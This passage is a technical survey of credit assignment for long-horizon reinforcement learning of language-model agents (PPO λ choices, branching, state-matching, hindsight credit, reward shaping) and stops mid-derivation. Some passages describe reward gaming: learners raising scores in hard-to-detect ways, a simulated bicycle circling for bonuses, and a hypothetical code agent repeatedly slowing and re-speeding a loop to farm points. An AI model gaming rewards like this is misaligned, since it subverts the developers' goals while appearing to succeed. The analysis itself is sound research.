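PPO often runs with λ = 0.95, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That is too low for a long answer if each token counts as an action. *VAPO* points out that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, so a token 100 places before the end receives almost no credit directly from the final reward. Its credit comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's value estimates over the next few dozen tokens.

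With a fixed λ below 1, PPO can also favour answers for their length alone. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* shows that it favours shorter answers when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. At λ = 0.95, the final reward reaches only about the last 20 tokens, but PPO averages over all tokens, so the reward's average effect weakens as the answer grows. Raising λ to 1 brings back the noise, which grows linearly with length according to the same analysis.

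Researchers have responded in two ways. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic trains directly on the final reward, which corresponds to λ = 1, while the policy keeps a lower value to limit noise. *VAPO* adopts this and also adjusts the policy's λ to the length L of each answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

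With α = 0.4, λ is about 0.99997 for an 80,000-token answer, and the first token still receives about 8% of the surprise at the end. That share is nearly the same for any long answer with the same α.

*VAPO* raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 60, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and about 50 for DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards tied groups. The method combines about seven changes, so the gain can't be attributed to λ alone. The result still shows that a critic can work on long answers if developers set it up carefully.

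Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, separated some of the causes. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. With λ = 0.99, training became unstable for two reasons:

- The critic's predictions strayed far outside the range from 0 to 1, although no probability of success can. Forcing them into that range stabilized training.
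- When the critic trained on targets that contained its own earlier predictions, it appeared to explain nearly all the variation in them while the policy's reward remained unsteady. Training it on the final reward alone gave a more honest picture of its accuracy and a steadier policy.

Once they had fixed both, λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but its scores on unseen competition problems soon fell. λ = 1 avoided this decline but learned more slowly, and the length-adjusted λ gave the best compromise. On a larger set of 40,300 problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, the critic-based method with one attempt per problem beat a version of GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, when both used the same total number of attempts.

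Much of an agent's transcript is tool output that the policy didn't write. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a method that skips those tokens, so a long compiler message doesn't weaken the link between a good edit and the final reward. It also reports that the critic must be trained extensively beforehand. Without that training, the critic's early mistakes carry over into the policy's advantages.

### A task with n necessary steps

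No method of dividing credit helps if the agent receives no reward. If a task has n necessary sub-steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ, as with the agent that had to get all 40 turns right. With q = 0.9 and n = 50, the probability of success is about 0.5%.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, worked out what this does to the policy gradient. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the pushes that the actions in each sub-step exert on the weights, measured along one direction. Under a pass-or-fail reward without a baseline, one attempt's estimate of the gradient is the sum of these pushes if the attempt succeeds, and 0 if it fails. The signal-to-noise ratio follows in four steps:

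1. Over all attempts, each push averages zero, because the pushes on all possible actions cancel. Among attempts that get the sub-step right, it averages some amount m, which is the useful signal.
2. A successful attempt therefore contributes about nm. Since this happens with probability qⁿ, the average estimate is qⁿ · nm.
3. The average of the squared estimate is about qⁿ · (nm)² when n is large. The squared average, which has to be subtracted to get the variance, is much smaller because it contains q²ⁿ. The spread is the square root of the variance, or about q^(n/2) · nm.
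4. Dividing the average by the spread leaves

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{q^{n}\, nm}{q^{n/2}\, nm} = q^{n/2}$$

The ratio is thus the square root of the success probability, qⁿ. Subtracting a baseline of qⁿ adds a little noise from the failures but doesn't change how fast the ratio falls as n grows. Averaging over N attempts multiplies the ratio by √N, so raising it to 1 takes about 1/qⁿ attempts, which is also the average number needed to see one success. The table assumes q = 0.9.

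| Necessary sub-steps | Chance of success | Signal-to-noise ratio of one attempt | Attempts needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.59 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.072 | 194 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0052 | 38,000 |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 0.000027 | 1.4 billion |

At 80,000 tokens per attempt, the third row costs 3 billion tokens for one barely usable estimate of the gradient.

The most important assumption here is that the agent can't repair a mistake. If it notices a failed sub-step and can try once more with the same odds, q rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the chance of completing 50 sub-steps rises from 0.5% to 61%. An agent editing code can usually undo an edit, so a long attempt may contain few chances to fail permanently.

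The theorem also counts only the actions that matter. Real attempts include many that don't, such as listing a directory twice. Under equal credit, these add noise to every successful attempt and no signal. If an attempt contains k of them, each with spread s, the ratio becomes

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{q^{n/2}}{\sqrt{1 + k s^2/(nm)^2}}$$

An attempt can grow longer by including more irrelevant actions or more necessary sub-steps, and necessary sub-steps increase the number of attempts needed much faster. Once irrelevant actions dominate the noise, having four times as many of them halves the signal-to-noise ratio, so the learner needs four times as many attempts. Adding 50 necessary sub-steps, each with success probability q = 0.9, multiplies the number of attempts needed by 194. A good critic can remove much of the noise from irrelevant actions by giving them credit near zero. It doesn't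 help with the low probability qⁿ of completing all n necessary sub-steps, because a critic trained only on failures correctly predicts 0 everywhere, which makes every temporal-difference error 0.

Fu and colleagues tested sparse rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems of different lengths. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using 400 million tokens at each length. Success rose from 13% to 68% at length 8, but only from 5.6% to 8.4% at length 16 and from 5.6% to 9.1% at length 24.

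The theorem doesn't fully explain this result. The untrained model did equally well at 16 and 24, although qⁿ should have fallen, and a 5.6% success rate still gives GRPO a fair number of successes to learn from. Some may have been lucky guesses, and reinforcing them teaches the model nothing about solving the problem.

### How long attempts have become

Zhang puts an answer to an easy school mathematics question at about 500 tokens, and an agent's total at typically between 100,000 and a million. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in a command-line terminal for up to 300 or more turns per task. Some agents now run much longer in use. *Marathoner* (2026) cites Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which worked on a piece of GPU code for more than 20 hours and made it over 50% faster. This is the running example at full scale, but it doesn't show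 that Moonshot trained the model on 20-hour attempts with one reward at the end.

### Is length itself the obstacle?

*What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, presents the case that sparse rewards will keep working as attempts get longer. At the time, models wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training, and Lambert expected the next kind of task to need 1 million to 100 million. The optimists' best precedent is mathematics and code, where many researchers had expected training to require models that check each reasoning step, but rewarding the final answer worked better at scale. On this view, the remaining work is mostly engineering, such as learning from attempts that finish at different times.

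Lambert is slightly pessimistic, because harder tasks allow fewer parallel tries and sparser rewards give the learner more room to raise its score in ways that are hard to detect. Existing long-running agents also have another possible explanation. OpenAI said it trained Deep Research, its agent for long web searches, with the same methods as its earlier reasoning model o1. Lambert takes this to mean that training makes a model more reliable at the individual tasks within a long attempt, while prompting and longer running times supply the rest. If so, an agent that runs for 20 hours is not evidence that one reward can train 20 hours of decisions.

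Robotics experiments give evidence that length by itself hurts learning. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on four hard simulated tasks, such as moving eight cubes with a robot arm. The methods learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts containing up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of them solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. A network 35 times larger didn't fix this.

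One experiment compared two critics on a combination lock, a line of states in which the right choice of two actions moves the agent forwards and the wrong one sends it back to the start. One critic learned from the prediction one step ahead, and the other from the prediction 64 steps ahead. On a lock of 4,096 states, the 64-step target shortens the chain of predictions that learn from other predictions from 4,096 links to 64. The one-step critic got worse faster as the lock grew. Its predictions agreed with its own targets about as well as the 64-step critic's did, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal.

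Looking further ahead also helped on the robot tasks, as did splitting the policy into one part that picks a subgoal and another that reaches it. Only a method that did both made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not reach a 100% success rate on all four.

The lock experiment shows that bootstrapping accumulates bias over a long horizon. Equal credit doesn't bootstrap, and neither does a critic trained directly on the final reward. The experiment therefore supports the settings that *VAPO* and Qi and colleagues chose, but it gives little evidence about whether a single final reward can train a language model over a long attempt. Splitting the policy might still help there, since it makes each decision simpler.

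*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that cutting the horizon by training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. In the running example, ten turns spent building an accurate timer would look wasted if the agent were judged on ten-turn segments.

Some theory suggests that long horizons need not make learning much harder. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruosong Wang and colleagues (2020) studied environments with a fixed set of states and a total reward between 0 and 1 whatever the horizon. They proved that the data needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. This is less reassuring for language models, because each new transcript is a new state, so the number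 of states grows enormously as attempts get longer.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study the case closest to an agent's, in which the learner sees only one reward, at the end. The number of attempts their algorithm needs grows at most with the cube of the horizon, so a task ten times as long could take 1,000 times as many attempts. That growth is steep but far from exponential. The bound also depends on the variety of situations that different policies can reach, which can become huge when every choice leads somewhere new. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) showed earlier, in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, that a learner can learn efficiently from even a single yes-or-no label per attempt, provided the labels follow a known kind of formula.

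Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task where learning from only the final reward is exponentially harder than learning from a reward at each step. The difficulty grows with the number of features on which the reward depends, so a short task can be harder to learn than a long one.

The exponential decline that Fu and colleagues derived is therefore a property of the plain policy gradient, which makes no progress until the policy completes every sub-step by chance. The algorithm from Chen and colleagues instead tries policies that could still be good given the data collected so far. But it requires solving an optimization problem that is impractical for a large neural network, so for now it shows what is possible in theory and is not a practical way to train an agent.

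### Training runs with long horizons

Yang and colleagues ran perhaps the most direct test of the optimists' case. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model, using each task's own checking script to determine the reward. The training tasks were separate from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and the share of that benchmark the model solved rose from 43.8% to 64.0%.

This is consistent with the qⁿ formula. If the training tasks were about as hard as the benchmark, the model already succeeded on nearly half of them, so successes were common even though an attempt could take hundreds of turns.

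*Odysseus* (2026) compared methods with and without a critic by training a model that takes images as input to play one stretch of *Super Mario Land* that requires more than 100 turns. The methods without a critic were unstable, and among them only GRPO with an outcome reward improved noticeably. PPO with a small learned critic did much better. Adding intermediate rewards to GRPO didn't solve its problems, which suggests that they came from how GRPO assigned credit as well as from infrequent rewards.

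*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) examined the trade-off more systematically. GRPO can make up for its coarser credit assignment and catch up with PPO if each update uses enough attempts, but the number it needs grows with the horizon and the complexity of the task. When the computing budget is small, PPO does better, even after counting the compute used to train its critic. With a large budget, GRPO reaches the same performance with less compute. The two language-model settings differ in more than length, so only the paper's simpler control tasks isolate the effect of length.

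Laboratories also have practical reasons to prefer a critic. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model trained on more than 10,000 software-engineering environments, describes graphics processors sitting idle while waiting for long attempts to finish. The remedy is to train continuously on whichever attempts are done. Groups of attempts at the same task are hard to use in such a system, because the first of 16 attempts may finish hours before the last, and the policy changes in the meantime. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore replaces groups with a critic and a single attempt per task.

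Yang and colleagues' model started training with a success rate far above zero. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026, *Tev*) trained agents on long, otherwise intractable tasks by replacing the single final reward with a reward for measured progress at each step.

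## Can credit be estimated step by step without changing the goal?

Replacing the final reward, as Hu and colleagues did, changes the agent's goal. A more cautious approach keeps the final reward as the only measure of success and estimates each turn's contribution to it. Zhang counted 47 methods of credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and April 2026. Four families of methods keep the final reward. One reruns attempts from the middle, another compares attempts that reach the same situation, a third predicts the result as an attempt unfolds, and the fourth works backwards from a known result.

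All four try to estimate how much a turn changed the chance of success. If the estimates are right on average, the policy gradient points in the same direction as it would with the final reward alone, but with less noise. If they are consistently wrong in the same direction, training drifts towards a different goal even though the reward is unchanged.

### Rerunning an attempt from the middle

In the five-turn example, a critic put the chance of success at 10% before the profiling turn and 60% after it. A developer can measure those chances instead of training a network to predict them, by returning the agent to that point, letting it finish the task several times and counting the successes. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this for mathematics answers. From each state $s_t$ they sampled K continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ with the current policy and computed

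$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

where R is the final reward. At the last step, the attempt's actual reward takes the place of $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. The resulting gradient is unbiased even with one continuation per state. To save compute, Kazemnejad and colleagues gave all the tokens in one reasoning step the same credit.

More continuations reduce the noise, but slowly. With eight at each end of a turn, the credit for profiling in the example is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, enough to see that the turn helped. The credit for the turn that introduced the bug is −0.05 with a standard error of 0.25, so its sign is very uncertain. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations at each end, although the errors also average out over many attempts.

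Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion weights, on competition problems and school word problems. They gave each method 64 training attempts per question and ran VinePPO with the settings they had tuned for PPO, so the two methods differed only in how they estimated values. With nine continuations per state, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods. With the small model, its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time. With the larger model, its updates took up to twice as long, and it matched PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds of the time. The comparison with GRPO is less informative, because the 64 attempts don't include VinePPO's continuations, and GRPO might have used that extra compute for a larger group of attempts.

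They also checked PPO's critic against success rates measured from 256 continuations. The critic explained 70–90% of the variation in results, which usually counts as good. But for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. These tests predate Qi and colleagues' fixes to critic training, so they are evidence only about ordinary PPO critics.

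### What branching adds to the bill

Suppose the agent that speeds up a program makes a 40-turn attempt, and the developer runs eight continuations from the end of each of turns 10, 20 and 30. These 24 continuations last 30, 20 or 10 turns, depending on where they start, so together they use as many turns as 12 full attempts.

| | Ordinary attempt | With three branch points |
|---|---|---|
| Endings to score | 1 | 25 |
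| Turns | 40 | 520 |
| Tokens | 80,000 | 1.04 million |
| Tokens for a group of 16 | 1.28 million | 16.6 million |

Branching this way gives separate credit to four stretches of ten turns, but the turns within each stretch still share the same credit. With the same number of tokens, GRPO could compare 208 full attempts instead of 16, which would cut the noise in its estimates by a factor of about 3.6. Branching also increases the timing needed to score a group of 16 from 8 GPU-hours to 200, at the 30 minutes per timing that *CUDA-L1* used.

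Rollout trees recover some of this compute by training on the continuations too. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for estimating the compute needed. A continuation from a random point takes about half the compute of a full attempt, so M attempts with N continuations each take as much as M(1 + N/2) full ones. Four attempts with six continuations each take the same compute as 16 full attempts but produce 28 endings. The endings are not independent, because those that share a beginning also share its mistakes. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) branches at whole agent steps and reports better results than independent attempts while using a smaller budget.

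Most of the newer work concerns where to branch. *ProbePO* (2026) takes eight continuations at a few selected points in each answer, much like the calculation above. *SIPO* (2026) grows a tree for search agents in rounds, branching where the agent's output was most surprising and penalizing points that already have many branches. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026), a separate scorer rates unfinished attempts, and the method extends the promising ones and stops the rest. This saves compute, but if the scorer underrates attempts that start slowly, training will rarely include one that succeeds.

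*Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) is the closest of these to the running example. It samples several ideas for one problem and several implementations of each idea, then credits the idea and the code separately, so an idea can earn credit even if one implementation has a bug. In the Stanford experiment by Si and colleagues, by contrast, a crash scored 0 and counted against the idea.

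All of this requires returning to an earlier state. For a mathematics answer, the state is the text so far, and feeding it back to the model restores it exactly. An agent that edits code also needs its files and running processes restored, which a snapshot of the machine can usually do. If an agent has changed a live website or sent an email, the earlier state can't be restored.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

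Branching creates several attempts that share a state. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, looked for shared states in attempts that GRPO had already made. Their method, GiGPO, collects every action taken from the same state across a group of attempts and compares what followed. Each action's advantage is

$$A_t = A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega\,\frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

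$A^{\text{attempt}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage, and ω, which they set to 1, weights the second term. $R_t$ is the final reward, discounted by the number of steps remaining. The mean and standard deviation cover only the actions taken from that state.

The example for GiGPO comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. One agent opens the second search result, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first and buys the right item. Another agent clicks through to the next page from the same results and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the three choices have returns of 0.95 for the first result, 0.86 for the second and 0 for the next page, so their advantages are about 0.8, 0.6 and −1.4. The ranking is right, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. Without the discount, the right and wrong clicks would get equal credit, but the discount also pushes the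 policy towards shorter attempts.

Feng and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling an object and putting it away. They used groups of eight attempts and averaged results over three training runs. With the larger model, success on ALFWorld rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.8% under their method, and on WebShop from 66.1% to 72.8%. The extra calculation added about half a second to a training step of 363 seconds.

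Early in training, the agents often looped or made invalid moves, which repeated so many states that fewer than 35% appeared only once. Late in training, most states appeared six to eight times because all eight attempts followed much the same route. These matches help little, since the attempts also tend to choose the same action, which leaves little to compare. If no state repeats, the second term is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

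Comparing actions taken from matching states can also mislead. Suppose two agents look at the same unmodified loop, but only one has profiled the program and learned that this loop is the bottleneck. Comparing their next edits would credit the edit for what the profiling had achieved. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias and found it substantial, though smaller than GRPO's. Its method, HGPO, compares each action within several nested groups. Members of the broadest group share the current state, members of the next also share the previous state, and so on. Groups that share more history get more weight.

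Exact matches become rare as more of the history has to match. In WebShop, 90% of steps had a match on the current state alone, 59% when one earlier state also had to match, 40% with two earlier states, 21% with three and 9% with four. Training failed when He and colleagues used only steps whose whole remembered history matched. An agent that edits code will have even fewer matches, because two attempts rarely leave identical files after the first few edits.

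With the 1.5-billion-weight model and a memory of four steps, HGPO's success rate on WebShop was 78.1%, compared with 73.2% for GiGPO. Lengthening GiGPO's memory from two steps to four had raised its success rate by more, from 66.5% to 73.2%. With the larger model and the longer memory, HGPO's average gain over GiGPO was 0.13 percentage points.

Merging all the attempts into one graph is another way to get more from repeated states. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes an earlier method, GraphGPO, which credits each move by how much it reduces the agent's shortest-path distance to a successful end in the graph.

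### Predicting the result as the attempt unfolds

A trained network can estimate the chance of success without any matching states. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained one to predict an attempt's final reward from its beginning, then credited each step with the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = g(\tau_{1:t}) - g(\tau_{1:t-1})$$

Here g is the network and $\tau_{1:t}$ is the attempt up to step t. If g's predictions match a critic's, the credits equal one-step credit. Unlike a temporal-difference critic, g learns only from the final rewards of completed attempts. This difference matters over long delays, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning can need exponentially many updates to correct its bias.

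They also proved that redistributing a reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the redistributed rewards in each attempt add up to the original one, because every policy then earns the same total as before. This holds however badly the network divides the reward.

The guarantee covers the reward but not every way of learning from it. If the learner trains each turn only on that turn's redistributed reward, the network's errors bias learning, as they do with one-step credit, so its predictions still need to be accurate.

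Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe another problem, which they call explaining away. If the last test log shows the program's runtime, the network can predict the reward from that log without learning that profiling at turn 2 made the difference.

The RUDDER paper reports that, on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, its method learned much faster than averaging final rewards and exponentially faster than eligibility traces. On Atari video games, adding RUDDER to PPO raised scores, with the largest gains in games where rewards arrive late. These experiments began with untrained agents and did not involve language models.

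*RREDCoT* (2026) adapts the idea to long written reasoning and gives credit to segments of text. It can estimate the expected reward at each segment from a small set of known correct answers, whereas RUDDER had to train an extra network. This suits mathematics exercises, but not the task of speeding up a program when no faster version is known.

Some methods spread credit without keeping the total reward fixed. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, to decide which steps led to the ending. It adds positive or negative rewards to those steps on top of the full final reward. Because this can change an attempt's total, RUDDER's guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

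### Working backwards from the result

Suppose the agent profiles the program in 10% of its attempts, but 60% of its successful attempts include profiling. Seeing a success makes it six times likelier that the agent profiled, which suggests that profiling helped. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned this reasoning into an estimator. Let π(a|s) be the usual probability of action a in state s, and h(a|s, z) its probability among attempts from that state that ended with reward z. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two measures how much the action changed the chance of that result:

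$$\frac{h(a\mid s,z)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(z\mid s,a)}{P(z\mid s)}$$

The advantage is then

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\right) Z\right]$$

where Z is the final reward and the average covers attempts that took action a. In the example, a successful attempt that profiled earns 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.83 for doing so, and a failed one earns 0. If 60% of the attempts that profile succeed, the average is 0.50, exactly the rise from 10% to 60%. An action that is equally common in all attempts and in successful ones gets no credit.

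Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased when h is exact. In practice, they trained a second network to predict which action the agent had taken, given the state and the result. They tested the method on three tiny problems, averaging 100 runs of each. In one, the agent could either walk along a chain of five states or take a shortcut to the end. A variant that conditions on future states could credit the shortcut using attempts that had taken the long way, so it learned faster than the standard policy gradient. That would be valuable for a policy that almost never rewrites its algorithm. But the variant needs probabilities for the actions the agent did not take, and a language model has far too many possible messages to list. In 2021, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described learning h efficiently from limited data as an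 open question.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates credit for language models without the second network. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and scores each action the model took by the probability the model then assigns to it. HCAPO divides each score by the average score in the same attempt and multiplies the result by the discounted final reward. It then normalizes the product and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

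The average score is a rough substitute for π. Suppose that, given the outcome, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a typical token of "run the tests" and 0.60 to a typical token of the profiling command. HCAPO then gives the tests more credit, even though the agent always runs them and they made no difference. The original formula gives profiling a ratio of 6 and the tests a ratio of 1. Because of this substitution, the proof that hindsight credit is unbiased does not cover HCAPO, and support for it has to come from experiments.

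Those experiments used the same tasks and models as GiGPO's. With the 7-billion-weight model, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, against 90.8% and 72.8% for GiGPO. The standard deviations between runs were 1.3 to 3.2 points, so these differences could be noise. Tan and colleagues copied the GiGPO and GRPO results from earlier papers. On seven search-based question sets, they report an average of 48.3%, but the seven figures in their table average 47.3%, close to GiGPO's 47.2%. The hindsight calculation took 8.3% of training time. *GraphHCA* replaces the extra pass through the model with a closed-form calculation.

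### Removing a step to see what changes

Hindsight credit estimates statistically what would have happened without an action. Sometimes a developer can test this directly. If an attempt made five edits to a program, for example, a script can undo one, rerun the tests and time the result, using machine time but no tokens.

Assigning credit by removing edits one at a time can give the wrong total when the edits depend on each other. Suppose two edits together save 100 microseconds but neither saves anything alone. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each gets credit for 100, and the total is twice the real saving. If instead either edit alone would save the full 100, removing one loses nothing and both get zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages an edit's contribution over every order in which the edits could have been made, which gives each edit 50 in both cases.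 This requires timing 32 combinations for five edits and about a million for 20.

Zhang lists two language-model methods, C3 and CCPO, that remove one turn at a time, and a third, SCAR, that uses Shapley values. *MemCalib* (2026), which trains agents to use stored memories well, moves credit between tokens according to counterfactual signals but keeps each response's average advantage fixed, so no response gains or loses weight overall. The tokens that receive the most credit may still not be the important ones.

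Only some turns can be undone this way. If the agent read a profiler's output at turn 2, undoing that turn requires rerunning the attempt from there to see what the agent would have written without the output.

### When almost every attempt fails

If a pass-or-fail reward is 0 in every attempt, as it often is near a local optimum, the methods above have little or nothing to divide:

- From a state with a 0.1% chance of success, eight continuations all fail 99.2% of the time. Branching then estimates a value of 0 at both ends of the turn and gives it no credit.
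- GiGPO compares actions whose returns are all 0, so every difference is 0.
- A return predictor trained only on failures gives no credit, just like a critic.
- In the hindsight formula, Z = 0 makes the credit 0, and without successes there is nothing from which to learn h.

Counterfactual removal can sometimes avoid this problem. Suppose an agent makes a useful edit at turn 12 and breaks the program at turn 38. Undoing the second edit may leave a working program that beats the record, which would make the failed attempt a success and identify turn 38 as the mistake. This method works only when the edits are separable.

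Branching becomes much more useful once one success exists. At p = 0.001, another success takes about a thousand attempts on average, whereas branching three times from the first takes about as much sampling as 12 attempts and narrows down which ten turns mattered. Branching only from successful attempts biases the estimate towards decisions that worked out, so it no longer equals the true gradient. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) uses actions from successful attempts to guide where a tree branches. Early in training it also relies more on imitation, which reinforces rare actions faster.

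*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rarity problem. When a model with 1.5 billion weights attempted several long tasks, 96.5% of its early attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups of eight attempts contained no success. If all tasks were equally hard, only 75% of groups would lack a success, so successes were concentrated on the easier tasks. But when people and a strong language model examined the failed attempts, they found something useful in 72.2% of the actions, such as a valid move or measurable progress.

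Before training, TRCA has a language model write a checklist for each type of task, covering useful information found, necessary operations completed and invalid actions. During training, each step earns or loses points according to the checklist, with most of the weight on items that the attempt satisfies for the first time. TRCA adds these points to the final reward and compares steps taken from similar states. If a group contains no success, training relies mainly on the points.

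TRCA gives up the condition that the other methods try to keep, because an attempt can earn reward for completing the checklist even if it fails at the task. Where the final reward most often gives no signal, the checklist in effect becomes the goal.

TRCA helped the agent learn earlier. On the ALFWorld task of finding and placing two objects, it reached 69.2% success after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400. That comparison leaves out GiGPO and HCAPO, the methods criticized in the TRCA paper, so it doesn't show how much better TRCA handles rare successes than they do. At the end of training, TRCA's success rate on ALFWorld was 92.0% and GraphGPO's was 91.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On WebShop, TRCA reached 78.4% and GraphGPO 75.5%.

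### The benchmarks behind these results

GiGPO, HGPO and HCAPO use the same number of attempts as GRPO and add little computation, so the comparisons between them and GRPO are at nearly equal compute. No test has compared all four families on one long agent task with equal compute, or branching with a larger GRPO group on a task like speeding up a program.

Even the existing comparisons are shakier than they look. The table collects success rates for the 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, which all four papers used.

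| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| GRPO | 83.3% | 75.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | Feng and colleagues |
| GiGPO, four-step memory | 95.6% | 77.8% | He and colleagues |
| HGPO, four-step memory | 96.0% | 79.3% | He and colleagues |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% | Tan and colleagues |
| GraphGPO | 93.3% | 80.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
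| TRCA | 94.5% | 83.8% | Zhang and colleagues |

GRPO's WebShop score differs by nine points between two papers, and the higher score beats the original results for both GiGPO and HCAPO, which were meant to improve on GRPO. On ALFWorld, step-level credit still has an advantage, though GiGPO's shrinks from 13 points to about 7. Memory length also affects the scores, so a fair ranking would require running every method with the same memory and equally careful tuning.

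The tasks are also narrow. *AttnSR*, from November 2026, tests on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a similar text simulation of school science experiments. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps and WebShop 30, and Tan and colleagues found that trained agents finished a WebShop task in six to eight. The models are small, and several methods already exceed 90% on ALFWorld, which makes it hard to tell which method is better. Equal credit probably does less damage over eight steps than over 40 turns, so these tests may understate the value of step-level credit on long tasks. Matching states are also much easier to find in these tasks than in a codebase.

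## What do rewards for partial progress gain and cost?

Step-by-step credit divides the reward that an attempt has earned, so it helps little when every attempt fails. A reward for partial progress gives the agent extra points for steps that appear to lead towards the goal, whether or not it gets there. An agent that never succeeds can learn from these points, but it may learn to collect them instead of reaching the goal.

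### When a bonus changes the best policy

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a bicycle on a path with four positions and a goal at the end. Each move along the path loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100, so riding straight there earns 100 − 3 = 97. With a bonus of 3 points for each forward move along the path, the direct route earns 106. But moving forwards and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever, so the best policy never reaches the goal. If attempts have a time limit, the best policy shuttles back and forth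 and goes to the goal only at the last moment.

The agent that speeds up programs could exploit a similar bonus. If it earned a point each time an edit made some function faster, it could repeatedly slow a loop down and speed it up again, earning a point each cycle.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving each bonus only once stops the loop but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose success earns 1 point and running the profiler earns 0.6 points, once. A policy that always profiles but never succeeds then earns 0.6, more than the average of 0.5 for a policy that never profiles but succeeds half the time.

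### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids these effects. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that moves to a better state gains points, and it pays them back if it retreats. The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged adds up the discounted bonuses over an attempt that passes through the states s₀ to s_T:

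$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

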